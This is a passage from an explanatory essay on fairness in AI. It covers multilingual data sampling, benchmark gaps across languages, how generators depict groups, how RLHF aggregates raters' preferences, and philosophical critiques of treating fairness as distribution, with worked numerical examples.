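The algorithms in those experiments chose among people who wanted an interview or were waiting for trial. A generative model, which writes text or draws pictures on request, has no list of applicants, but it can work better in some languages, show some groups more often, and give answers that suit some users more than others. To apply the three rules to such a model, a developer first has to decide what is being shared.

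### Sampling languages

A language model learns from text, and its developer decides how much text in each language to use. If language *i* has nᵢ units of text, a common formula gives it this share of the training data:

pᵢ = nᵢ^α / Σ nⱼ^α,

where the sum covers all the languages. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), which applies the formula to recordings of Chinese dialects, explains that an α of 1 follows the size of the data and an α of 0 treats every dialect equally. Values in between give small dialects more than their natural share.

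Suppose one language has 90 units of text and another has 10, and training uses 100 units. At α = 0.5 the weights are √90 ≈ 9.5 and √10 ≈ 3.2, so the shares are 75% and 25%.

| α | Larger language | Smaller language | Times the model reads the smaller language's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5 |

An α of 1 corresponds to proportionality to the amount of text, and an α of 0 to equal outcomes for languages. Compensation would support a lower α for a language that has little text because of injustice, for example because a colonial government kept it out of schools. But the formula treats that language the same as one that has little text because few people speak it.

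Google's multilingual BERT model introduced this kind of sampling in 2019, and later developers have usually set α between about 0.2 and 0.7, according to *How Robust is Neural Machine Translation to Language Imbalance* (2022). *Massively Multilingual ASR* (2020) tested different values on a speech recognition model for 50 languages. Lowering α generally helped small languages and hurt large ones, but the small languages did best at 0.5. Full equality, an α of 0, left both groups worse off than an α of 0.5 did, probably because the model trained on small datasets too often and learned their quirks. *UniMax* (2023) addresses this problem by sharing the training budget as evenly as possible while capping how many times the model trains on any text. With a cap of two passes, the smaller language in the example would get 20 units and the larger one 80.

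Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found another drawback of equality when they trained small models for *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. English made up 40% of the data, and up to 400 other languages shared the rest. With 400 languages, the average score on English tests was 49.6% when the other languages' shares were proportional to the size of their data, and 42.1% when an α of about 0.3 made the shares more equal. The lower α meant less data from languages such as German and French, which help a model learn English, and more noisy text from very small languages.

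Training data also differ from places on a course because a developer can sometimes add text in one language without removing text in another. When Foroutan and colleagues kept the amount of non-English text fixed and added English until it made up 60% of the total, performance in the other languages hardly changed, so cutting the English text would have helped nobody. When they instead fixed the total amount of text, predictions in the other languages got worse once English exceeded about 40%. They recommend spending money on collecting and cleaning text in small languages before rebalancing. That would also be a better form of compensation, since training repeatedly on the same small amount of text does not replace text that nobody had the chance to write.

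In practice, the mix can stay close to proportional. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) calculates that sampling by word count would make English 94.3% of a training mix for Southeast Asia. It uses an α of about 0.83 to reduce the English share to 89.7%, matching the training data of Meta's Llama 2 model.

### Counting speakers or counting languages

The amount of text in a language is a poor guide to how many people would use a model in that language. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing them. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many as Igbo, with about 31 million. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the least-served languages gained about four each. The counts measure developers' effort, not the models' quality,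 but they suggest that dividing that effort in proportion to speakers would give languages very different shares from their present ones.

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a measure that makes this choice explicit. The utility of a technology in a language, u, is its performance divided by the best possible performance, or by the best in any language if nobody knows the limit. The measure is a weighted average of these utilities:

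M = Σ dᵢuᵢ, with dᵢ = nᵢ^τ / Σ nⱼ^τ,

where n is now the number of speakers. A τ of 1 counts every speaker equally, and a τ of 0 counts every language equally. Suppose two languages have 90 million and 10 million speakers, and utilities of 0.9 and 0.4.

| τ | M | Gain in M if the larger language improves by 0.1 | Gain in M if the smaller language improves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
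| 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The choice of τ changes which languages developers should work on next. With a τ of 1, Blasi and colleagues' priorities include Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which already have good technology but so many speakers that small improvements matter. With intermediate values, the priorities are populous, badly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. With values near 0, they are languages of small communities, such as Warlpiri in Australia. Research has followed none of these priorities closely. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did.

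Counting speakers equally can leave small communities with nothing, but counting languages equally gives each speaker of a language with 1,000 speakers 100,000 times the weight of each speaker of a language with 100 million. It also ignores people's other languages, though a Breton speaker who can use a French model loses less than someone who speaks only an unsupported language. Even when the measure counts languages equally (τ = 0), it gives no priority to the worse-served language, because an improvement from 0.9 to 1 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.5. A developer who cares most about the worst-served speakers would need a maximin rule instead.

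### The gaps in 2026

The best models now answer exam questions almost as well in many other languages as in English, but the gaps are larger for smaller models and harder tasks. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports each model's scores in other languages on a multiple-choice knowledge test as a percentage of its English score. *DeepSEA* (2026) tests models in Southeast Asian languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that carry out tasks with tools such as email and a calendar, in ten widely spoken languages besides English.

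| Test | Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, relative to English | Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 98.5% (Yoruba) |
| Knowledge, relative to English | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 87.0% (Yoruba) |
| Mathematical reasoning | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 (languages with little data) |
| Questions about a text | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.9 | 81.7 (languages with little data) |
| Agent tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% (average of ten) |
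| Agent tasks | Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6% | 38.2% (average of ten) |

Easy tests can hide differences in how well models perform across languages. *XLGoBench* (2026) found that models solved simple algorithmic problems almost perfectly in every language it tested, and that differences appeared only at intermediate difficulty. Translation quality also remains uneven across languages. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 on sequences of languages with plenty of data and 79.4 on those with little, while the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8.

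Caciolai and colleagues analysed Claude Opus 4.7's failures in agent tasks and attribute 55% of the gap between English and other languages to the model, 35% to faulty translations of the tasks and 10% to the automatic grader. They also compared four sizes of an earlier Qwen model. Their figures imply that, from the smallest size to the largest, the success rate on a single attempt rose from about 18% to 32% in English and from about 10% to 19% on average in the other languages. Because the gap grew from 8 points to 13, the smallest model would rank above the largest under a rule of equal performance, even though speakers of the other languages would generally do much better with the largest.

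Developers report these gaps more readily than they set rules for how large the gaps may be. Anthropic notes that its models are particularly strong in widely spoken languages, but sets no limit on how much worse they may perform in others. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 had an average accuracy of 93.2% on a knowledge test in 42 languages. If each language has the same number of questions, this average weights languages equally, as a τ of 0 does, but it can hide a low score in any one language. Caciolai and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking gave no multilingual results.

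### How many generated doctors should be women?

Suppose 40% of a country's doctors are women, and users ask an image generator for 1,000 pictures of a doctor. Equal outcomes would require 500 pictures of women, and proportionality would require 400. Compensation would require more than 400, perhaps 600, to counter a stereotype that past exclusion helped create. Someone could also defend 500 as compensation, since it exceeds women's real share of the profession.

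A generator that always draws the most common kind of doctor would draw 1,000 men in 1,000 pictures. Therefore, even proportionality requires some randomness. The shares appear only across many requests, because a single picture shows either a man or a woman.

All three rules are difficult to apply to generated pictures of doctors. Equal shares are easy to define for women and men, but with five ethnic groups they would give 20% of the pictures to a group that makes up 2% of the population. Proportionality depends on which doctors the developer counts, because the share of women differs between countries, specialties and decades. If past exclusion has lowered that share, proportional pictures repeat the effect, and viewers may learn from them who belongs in the profession. Compensation requires the developer to decide how much to increase the share of women and for how long, and pictures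 that exaggerate the number of women could suggest that the barriers they face have already gone.

In 2024 Google's Gemini generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Miller writes in his article on Leben's book that Google had tried to make its image generator fairer with respect to race and gender. Leben argues that Google and OpenAI were right to correct their generators but chose the wrong corrections. A request for a doctor leaves the doctor's race and sex open, whereas a request for Nazi soldiers largely determines who should appear. A correction that increases diversity in both cases makes the picture of the soldiers inaccurate without treating anyone more fairly.

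*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *descriptive* tasks, which concern how the world is, from *normative* tasks, which concern how it should be. Many tests of bias, such as those that have a model complete "The woman worked as", don't specify which they are. A request for a picture of a doctor is similarly ambiguous, since the user may want either a realistic picture or an ideal one. Wang and colleagues recommend letting the user decide in such cases. Google Translate does this with the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", whose pronoun has no gender, by offering both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". An image generator could offer pictures of several doctors to choose from, though its developer would still have to decide how many of them should be women.

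### When to treat groups differently

Text models make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that Claude described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women, and that Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups identically.

Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. One question asks to which group a synagogue could restrict its search for an executive director, and the correct answer is Reform Jews, not Presbyterians. They calculate two scores:

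- *Difference awareness* is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the correct group.
- *Contextual awareness* is the number of those correct picks divided by itself plus the number of times the model wrongly distinguishes between groups in the second 1,000.

A model that picks the correct group 700 times and wrongly distinguishes between groups 300 times scores 70% on both measures. A model that picks the correct group every time but distinguishes between groups on every other question scores 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second, so a developer needs to look at both figures.

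In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Two of them scored at least 95% on popular fairness tests but rarely above 75% on either new measure. Telling models to be unbiased usually reduced their difference awareness. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after being told to be fair, it answered that neither sex was.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can recognise relevant differences but often fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier answer. They first asked each model whether the situation called for equal or different treatment, and then asked for a decision. They tested ten models on four sets of normative questions, and this method produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. This supports asking in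 two steps, but difference awareness does not count cases where a model wrongly distinguishes between groups. Wang and colleagues had found that prompts could raise difference awareness while lowering contextual awareness. Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting a model's first answer did not always improve its decision.

A deeper limitation of the normative questions is that their answer key depends on a view about justice. One set asks whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black or white Americans in an occupation. If Black Americans are underrepresented, the expected answer is to make the effort for them. This answer combines proportional representation as the standard with affirmative action as the remedy. Someone who consistently applied the view that employers should ignore race would get these questions wrong. Wang and colleagues accept that users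 with different values may prefer other tests.

### Whose preferences should a chatbot follow?

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. A reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with high scores.

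If all the ratings go into one reward model, the majority's taste can decide the result. In the usual model of such choices, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If 70% of raters prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer short ones, a detailed answer scores ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 more than a short one. If nothing else restrains the training, the chatbot then gives everyone detailed answers, including the raters who prefer short ones.

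Suppose an answer of medium length is also possible, and each group values the three answers as follows:

| Answer | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Short | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

The detailed answer has the highest average, while maximin selects the medium one. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies maximin to human preferences. In one of its small experiments, the majority and the minority disagreed about how positive and how short a model's responses should be. The trained model's responses were both very positive and concise, which satisfied both groups. Because a response can easily be both, this experiment does not show what happens when satisfying one group means disappointing the other.

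In the example, maximin would select the medium answer even if the minority made up only 1% of raters, reducing the average from 0.99 to 0.60. Maximin also requires the developer to compare how much different groups value an answer, and a group could gain influence by exaggerating its dissatisfaction.

A proportional rule would give detailed answers 70% of the time and short ones 30%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops such a rule for cases where nobody has recorded which group each rater belongs to. Comparisons between pairs of answers still put an upper limit on each group's size. If only 30% of raters prefer the short answer to the detailed one, at most 30% can like the short answer best, because anyone who likes it best also prefers it to the detailed one. The method includes a setting that moves the result from proportional shares towards the answer that would beat each of the others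 in a majority vote, here the detailed one. The paper proves that the method never chooses an answer if everybody prefers another, and reports supporting experiments on both simple and more complex problems.

A chatbot can give each kind of answer in proportion to how many users prefer it and still give many users a kind they don't prefer. If 70% of users prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer short ones, choosing at random in those proportions gives only 58% of users their favourite (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if everyone gets a detailed answer. Proportionality is also unsuitable for questions of fact. If 30% of raters prefer a false statement about vaccines, that does not justify having a chatbot make it 30% of the time.

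Compensation would give extra weight to raters from groups that developers have neglected. If each minority rater counts *w* times, the detailed answer wins when *w* is below about 1.6, the medium one when *w* is between about 1.6 and 3.5, and the short one when *w* is higher. As with Darlington's *k*, the developer has to choose the value of *w*. Past neglect is also a weak reason to give short answers to people who want detailed ones when the chatbot can ask each user which they prefer. The developer has to choose between the rules only where one answer or policy must apply to everybody, such as a policy on which requests the chatbot refuses.

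## Objections to treating fairness as distribution, 2022 to 2026

People who define fairness as equal outcomes, proportionality or compensation all assume that a system is fair if it distributes something in the right way. Since 2022, several critics have rejected that assumption or tried to limit it.

### A fair loan in an unfair city

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) imagines Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a large technology company has driven up the cost of housing. Her landlord evicts her so that he can renovate and charge more, and she cannot afford to rent anywhere else. She applies for a bank loan. The company's algorithm, which satisfies equality of opportunity, gives her the maximum amount.

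Suppose the loan is $12,000 and the cheapest available rent is $600 a month more than she can pay. The money lasts 20 months if she repays nothing in the meantime. After that she faces eviction again and owes $12,000 plus interest. A fairness measure for the loans does not capture any of this, because it compares only approvals and errors.

Kasirzadeh bases her explanation on the work of the political theorist Iris Marion Young. In Young's account, structural injustice exists when social processes threaten large groups with domination or deprivation while giving other people wide opportunities. Most people involved are pursuing their own goals within accepted rules. Mandy's landlord charges what the market will bear, the company's well-paid employees buy homes, and the city lets the company expand. Young holds that everyone who takes part shares a responsibility to change the process, even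 if no single person is to blame. How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise. In Mandy's city, the company has the most power and the tenants have the strongest interest in change.

Kasirzadeh's preprint stated that not all problems of social injustice have distributive solutions. The published paper makes the narrower claim that not all have "local" distributive solutions, meaning solutions within a single algorithm's decisions. The limit matters because a society also distributes housing, wages and political influence. A defender of distributive justice can reply that the company applied the theory in the wrong place. Rawls's principles concern a society's basic institutions, so they could be used to condemn the housing market directly. Kasirzadeh regards structural and distributive justice as complements. The bank must still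 choose its borrowers while the city reforms its housing, and Young's account provides no method for choosing them.

The objection is most damaging to proportionality, which takes the results of an unjust structure as given. Compensation and equal outcomes would give group B more places in the training programme, but neither ends the exclusion that keeps members of B from qualifying. If that exclusion continues, the programme must repeat the adjustment in every round.

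### Equal shares without equal standing

Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, argues that some unfair systems would still be wrong if everybody got an equal share. In one of Kong's cases, LGBTQ video makers sued YouTube, alleging that its algorithms had flagged harmless videos as adult content for containing words such as "gay" or "transgender", which cost the makers advertising income. If YouTube repaid all the lost income without removing the flags, the makers would be no worse off financially than anyone else, but the platform would still be treating an ordinary mention of gay people as indecent.

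Researchers call the lost income an *allocative harm* and the degrading label a *representational harm*. Kong explains the wrong of the label through relational equality, the ideal behind Zhang's proposal to lower Black defendants' risk scores. Elizabeth Anderson describes three kinds of hierarchy that prevent people from relating as equals:

- *Esteem*: public stereotypes stigmatise some groups and honour others.
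- *Standing*: institutions give less weight to some groups' interests.
- *Domination*: some people are subject to the arbitrary and unaccountable power of others.

YouTube's flags raise a problem of esteem. Airport body scanners raise a problem of standing, because staff must select "male" or "female" for each passenger, and nonbinary passengers often set off an alarm on either setting. An airport could equalise search rates by searching other passengers at random, but the scanners would still have no setting for nonbinary people.

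Kong's criticisms of image and text generators apply to all three rules. If an image generator usually depicts shoplifters as poor-looking South Asian women, replacing half of them with rich-looking white men does not improve the portrayal of the women who remain. Matching the pictures to the proportions in a dataset has the same weakness. Adding favourable portrayals, the nearest equivalent to compensation, can also backfire. Kong cites Mickel and colleagues' finding that language models increasingly associate women with excellence and inspiration. In Kong's view, this presents success as the result of individual effort and shifts the blame onto women who do not succeed.

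Redistribution works better in some of Kong's other examples. Kong's research team asked Korean language models for stories about an unsolved murder involving a Pakistani and a Canadian, and the models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. Choosing the culprit at random would remove most of what is wrong with those stories.

A defender of distributive equality could also propose sharing respect equally. Kong answers that esteem and standing are relations between people and cannot be divided. Baumann and colleagues' formula allows a more practical reply, because it can count the same error as more harmful to one group than to another. Image software, for example, has labelled photographs of Black people "gorilla". Even if it mislabelled white people this way equally often, the label would degrade Black people more, because racists have long used the comparison to dehumanise them. An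 analyst could give the error more weight for Black people, but would have to justify that weight by appealing to this history of contempt, which is Kong's point.

Kong wants to keep distributive equality alongside relational equality, whereas Kong reads Zhang's position as purely relational. Lost income and missed job opportunities are wrongs too. The two kinds of equality can also support different ways of reaching the same result. In the Masakhane project, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries built translation data for African languages and made the decisions themselves. An outside company might have produced an equally accurate system, but the speakers would have had no say in it.

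The relational objection rarely settles how an institution should divide loans or training places. It matters more for systems that describe, classify or depict people.

### How close to the ideal, and for whom

Hertweck and colleagues accept that justice concerns distribution, but argue that group fairness measures test only whether a system falls further short of the ideal for one group than for another. In their view, an institution must also check how far people are from what they should get.

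The two checks can give opposite answers. Suppose everybody in a population of 2,000 needs one pill to recover from an illness, and justice requires that everyone gets it. Two clinics achieve these results:

| | Cured in group A (of 1,900) | Cured in group B (of 100) | Cured overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern clinic | 1,900 | 0 | 95% |
| Southern clinic | 19 | 1 | 1% |

The northern clinic is close to the ideal, but everyone it fails is in group B. The southern clinic treats the groups equally but fails almost everybody. A health service that had only these two options and strictly required equality between groups would have to choose the southern clinic, curing 20 people instead of 1,900. Hertweck and colleagues leave the balance between the two checks to moral judgement. They also consider replacing equality between groups with a minimum for each group. A minimum cure rate of 90% would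 rule out both clinics.

Group averages can mislead even when an institution wants everyone to have enough. Suppose each person needs 100 units of food. In one group of 100 people, 95 have 101 units and five have none, for an average of 96. In another, 95 have 99 units and five have 200, for an average of 104. Only the second group would meet a required average of 100, even though 95 of its members go short, compared with five in the first. Hertweck and colleagues therefore compare the share of each group that has enough. They object to Martinez and colleagues' maximin method on similar grounds, since the worst-off people may belong to a group whose average is high.

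Hertweck and colleagues call an unfair distribution of shortfalls "structural injustice", but note that Young used the term differently. They agree with Kasirzadeh that passing a statistical test does not prove that a system is just.

Their argument does not rule out any of the three rules for the training programme. Each one spreads the shortfalls evenly, but from a different ideal:

| Who should ideally get a place | Number (A, B) | Places (A, B) | Share who get one, in both groups |
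|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applies | 100, 100 | 30, 30 | 30% |
| Everyone who is qualified | 60, 30 | 40, 20 | 67% |
| Everyone who would have qualified without past exclusion | 60, 40 | 36, 24 | 60% |

Anyone who defends one of these divisions must therefore defend the ideal behind it. The argument is strongest against people who cite equal rates as proof of justice, because a system that fails nearly everyone equally could produce the same figures.

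### Equal results from unequal treatment

Equal rates can also hide how a model reached its decisions. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) distinguish equal outcomes from equal treatment and propose a way to measure equal treatment. Antonio Ferrara, a co-author, returns to the idea in his 2026 thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

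The measure relies on Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose a hiring model awards points for education and experience. Compared with the average applicant, everyone in group A gains ten points for education and loses ten for experience, and the reverse is true for everyone in group B. All the applicants have the same total, so demographic parity holds. But anyone who saw the breakdown of a score could tell which group the applicant belonged to.

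Mougan and colleagues define equal treatment as the absence of any such link:

S(f, X) ⊥ Z,

where f is the model, X is the information about a person, S is the list of contributions, Z is the person's group and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Their *Equal Treatment Inspector* tests for this in four steps:

1. Divide the data into three parts and train the model on one of them, unless a trained model already exists.
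2. Calculate the contributions for people in another part.
3. Train a further model, the Inspector, to guess each person's group from the contributions.
4. Test the Inspector on the remaining part. If it does better than chance, the groups' contributions differ.

Equal treatment in this sense implies demographic parity. The contributions add up to the prediction, apart from a constant, so if they are unrelated to group membership, the prediction must be too. The hiring example shows that demographic parity does not imply equal treatment.

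Mougan and colleagues tried the method on US census data with a model that predicts income. Racial groups were easier to tell apart from the inputs' contributions to the predictions than from the predictions alone. This is expected, because the contributions contain all the information in the predictions and more. Education was a strong source of the difference, and hours worked mattered less. The method shows an auditor which inputs to investigate and, unlike a test for equal true positive rates, does not require knowing people's true outcomes.

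The name "equal treatment" is harder to defend. The hiring model gives everyone the same points for the same education and experience, which many people would call equal treatment, but it fails the test because the groups have different qualifications. Mougan and colleagues attribute their ideal to libertarians such as Nozick, and object that equal outcomes can force a model to favour people from the group with worse prospects. But any model that passes their test also produces equal outcomes.

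In the training programme, 60% of A and 30% of B are qualified, so a model given only whether each applicant was qualified would fail the test if it used that information at all. The programme could pass by drawing lots among all 200 applicants, but then only about 27 of the 60 trainees would be qualified. Hinsch, who also separates procedure from results, would accept the original predictor because it is equally reliable for both groups.

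As a requirement, the test counts most against proportionality and compensation, because both deliberately give the groups different rates. When the test is used as a diagnostic tool, it mainly shows a limit of equal outcomes, since equal rates may result from large differences that cancel out.

### What audits have changed

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan questions whether an algorithm is the right thing to call fair or unfair. He co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, and describes the work as an exercise in disillusionment. He argues that people experience the decisions of a whole institution, whose results may have little to do with the statistical properties of its algorithm.

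Narayanan finds few cases in which an organisation dealt adequately with a discriminatory algorithm after someone exposed it. Facebook changed its system for delivering advertisements, Amazon abandoned its recruitment tool, and British police altered a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits these changes to public scrutiny and legal pressure, and considers them a real but small achievement for a decade of work.

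Bias audits of hiring software can miss a more basic problem, which is that the software may not predict job performance. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test its product's predictions. When journalists tested Retorio, a video interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video raised the applicant's score considerably. A tool that scored people at random could pass a bias audit, but it would still waste applicants' time and, in Narayanan's view, demean them by making them perform for a machine.

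He gives three reasons why attention to discrimination has not solved more problems. Sometimes the institution is broken, as when employers have no good way to identify who will do a job well. In other cases people cannot challenge a decision. A Dutch system wrongly accused people of welfare fraud without giving them a chance to appeal, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The remaining cases involve political disagreements that no formula can settle.

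Narayanan gives Amazon's free same-day delivery as an example of such a disagreement. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Amazon said it had chosen neighbourhoods by cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks this was unjust because it perpetuated past inequality, but he sees no technical answer to how large a gap is acceptable or how much of that inequality a retailer should repair. Researchers who set a limit on the gap are making a decision about redistribution, even if they present it as removing bias.

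### Studying the whole institution

Narayanan wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", which include the officials who set goals, the software, and the staff who apply its results. He cites the economist Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, where risk scores increased releases more for white defendants than for Black ones. The scores were no more biased than the judges, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas. Black and white defendants in the same county saw similar increases in releases.

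Suppose a rural county has 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and an urban county has 20 white and 80 Black defendants. If the scores raise the release rate by 20 percentage points in the rural county and five in the urban one, the rate across both counties rises by 17 points for white defendants and eight for Black defendants, and an audit of the scores alone would not find the cause.

Under the wider approach, institutions can also compare spending on a better model with other uses of the money. Suppose an agency has $100,000 for grants of $1,000. Without a model, it can make 100 grants, of which 75 go to people in need. If it spends $20,000 on a model that raises this share to 90%, it can make only 80 grants, of which 72 go to people in need. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, expanding access does more good than improving predictions.

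These examples show that the charge of a category error is only partly right. Comparing release rates by race is a distributive measure, and it would reveal the 17-point and eight-point increases in the two counties. Counting how many people in need get a grant is also a distributive measure. The mistake is to measure only the algorithm and judge the institution by the result. Narayanan and his textbook co-authors likewise regard a gap in error rates as a useful warning sign, but not as a constraint to satisfy.

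Judging the fairness of the institution instead of the algorithm does not settle which rule the institution should follow. The charge of hidden redistribution is most serious against compensation, and against equal outcomes when a developer describes them as a neutral correction. But Amazon's choice of neighbourhoods, which was closer to proportionality with expected profit as the quantity, also had a large effect on who got the service. An institution can avoid hiding redistribution by publishing the allowance it makes for a group, as Darlington proposed with *k* in 1971.

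Narayanan thinks the size of the allowance is a matter for democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections. He criticises fairness researchers for doing little to change public opinion, and points out that redistribution is broadly unpopular in the United States. A majority that benefits from an injustice may vote to keep it, which is one reason to let people challenge discrimination in court without first winning over the public.
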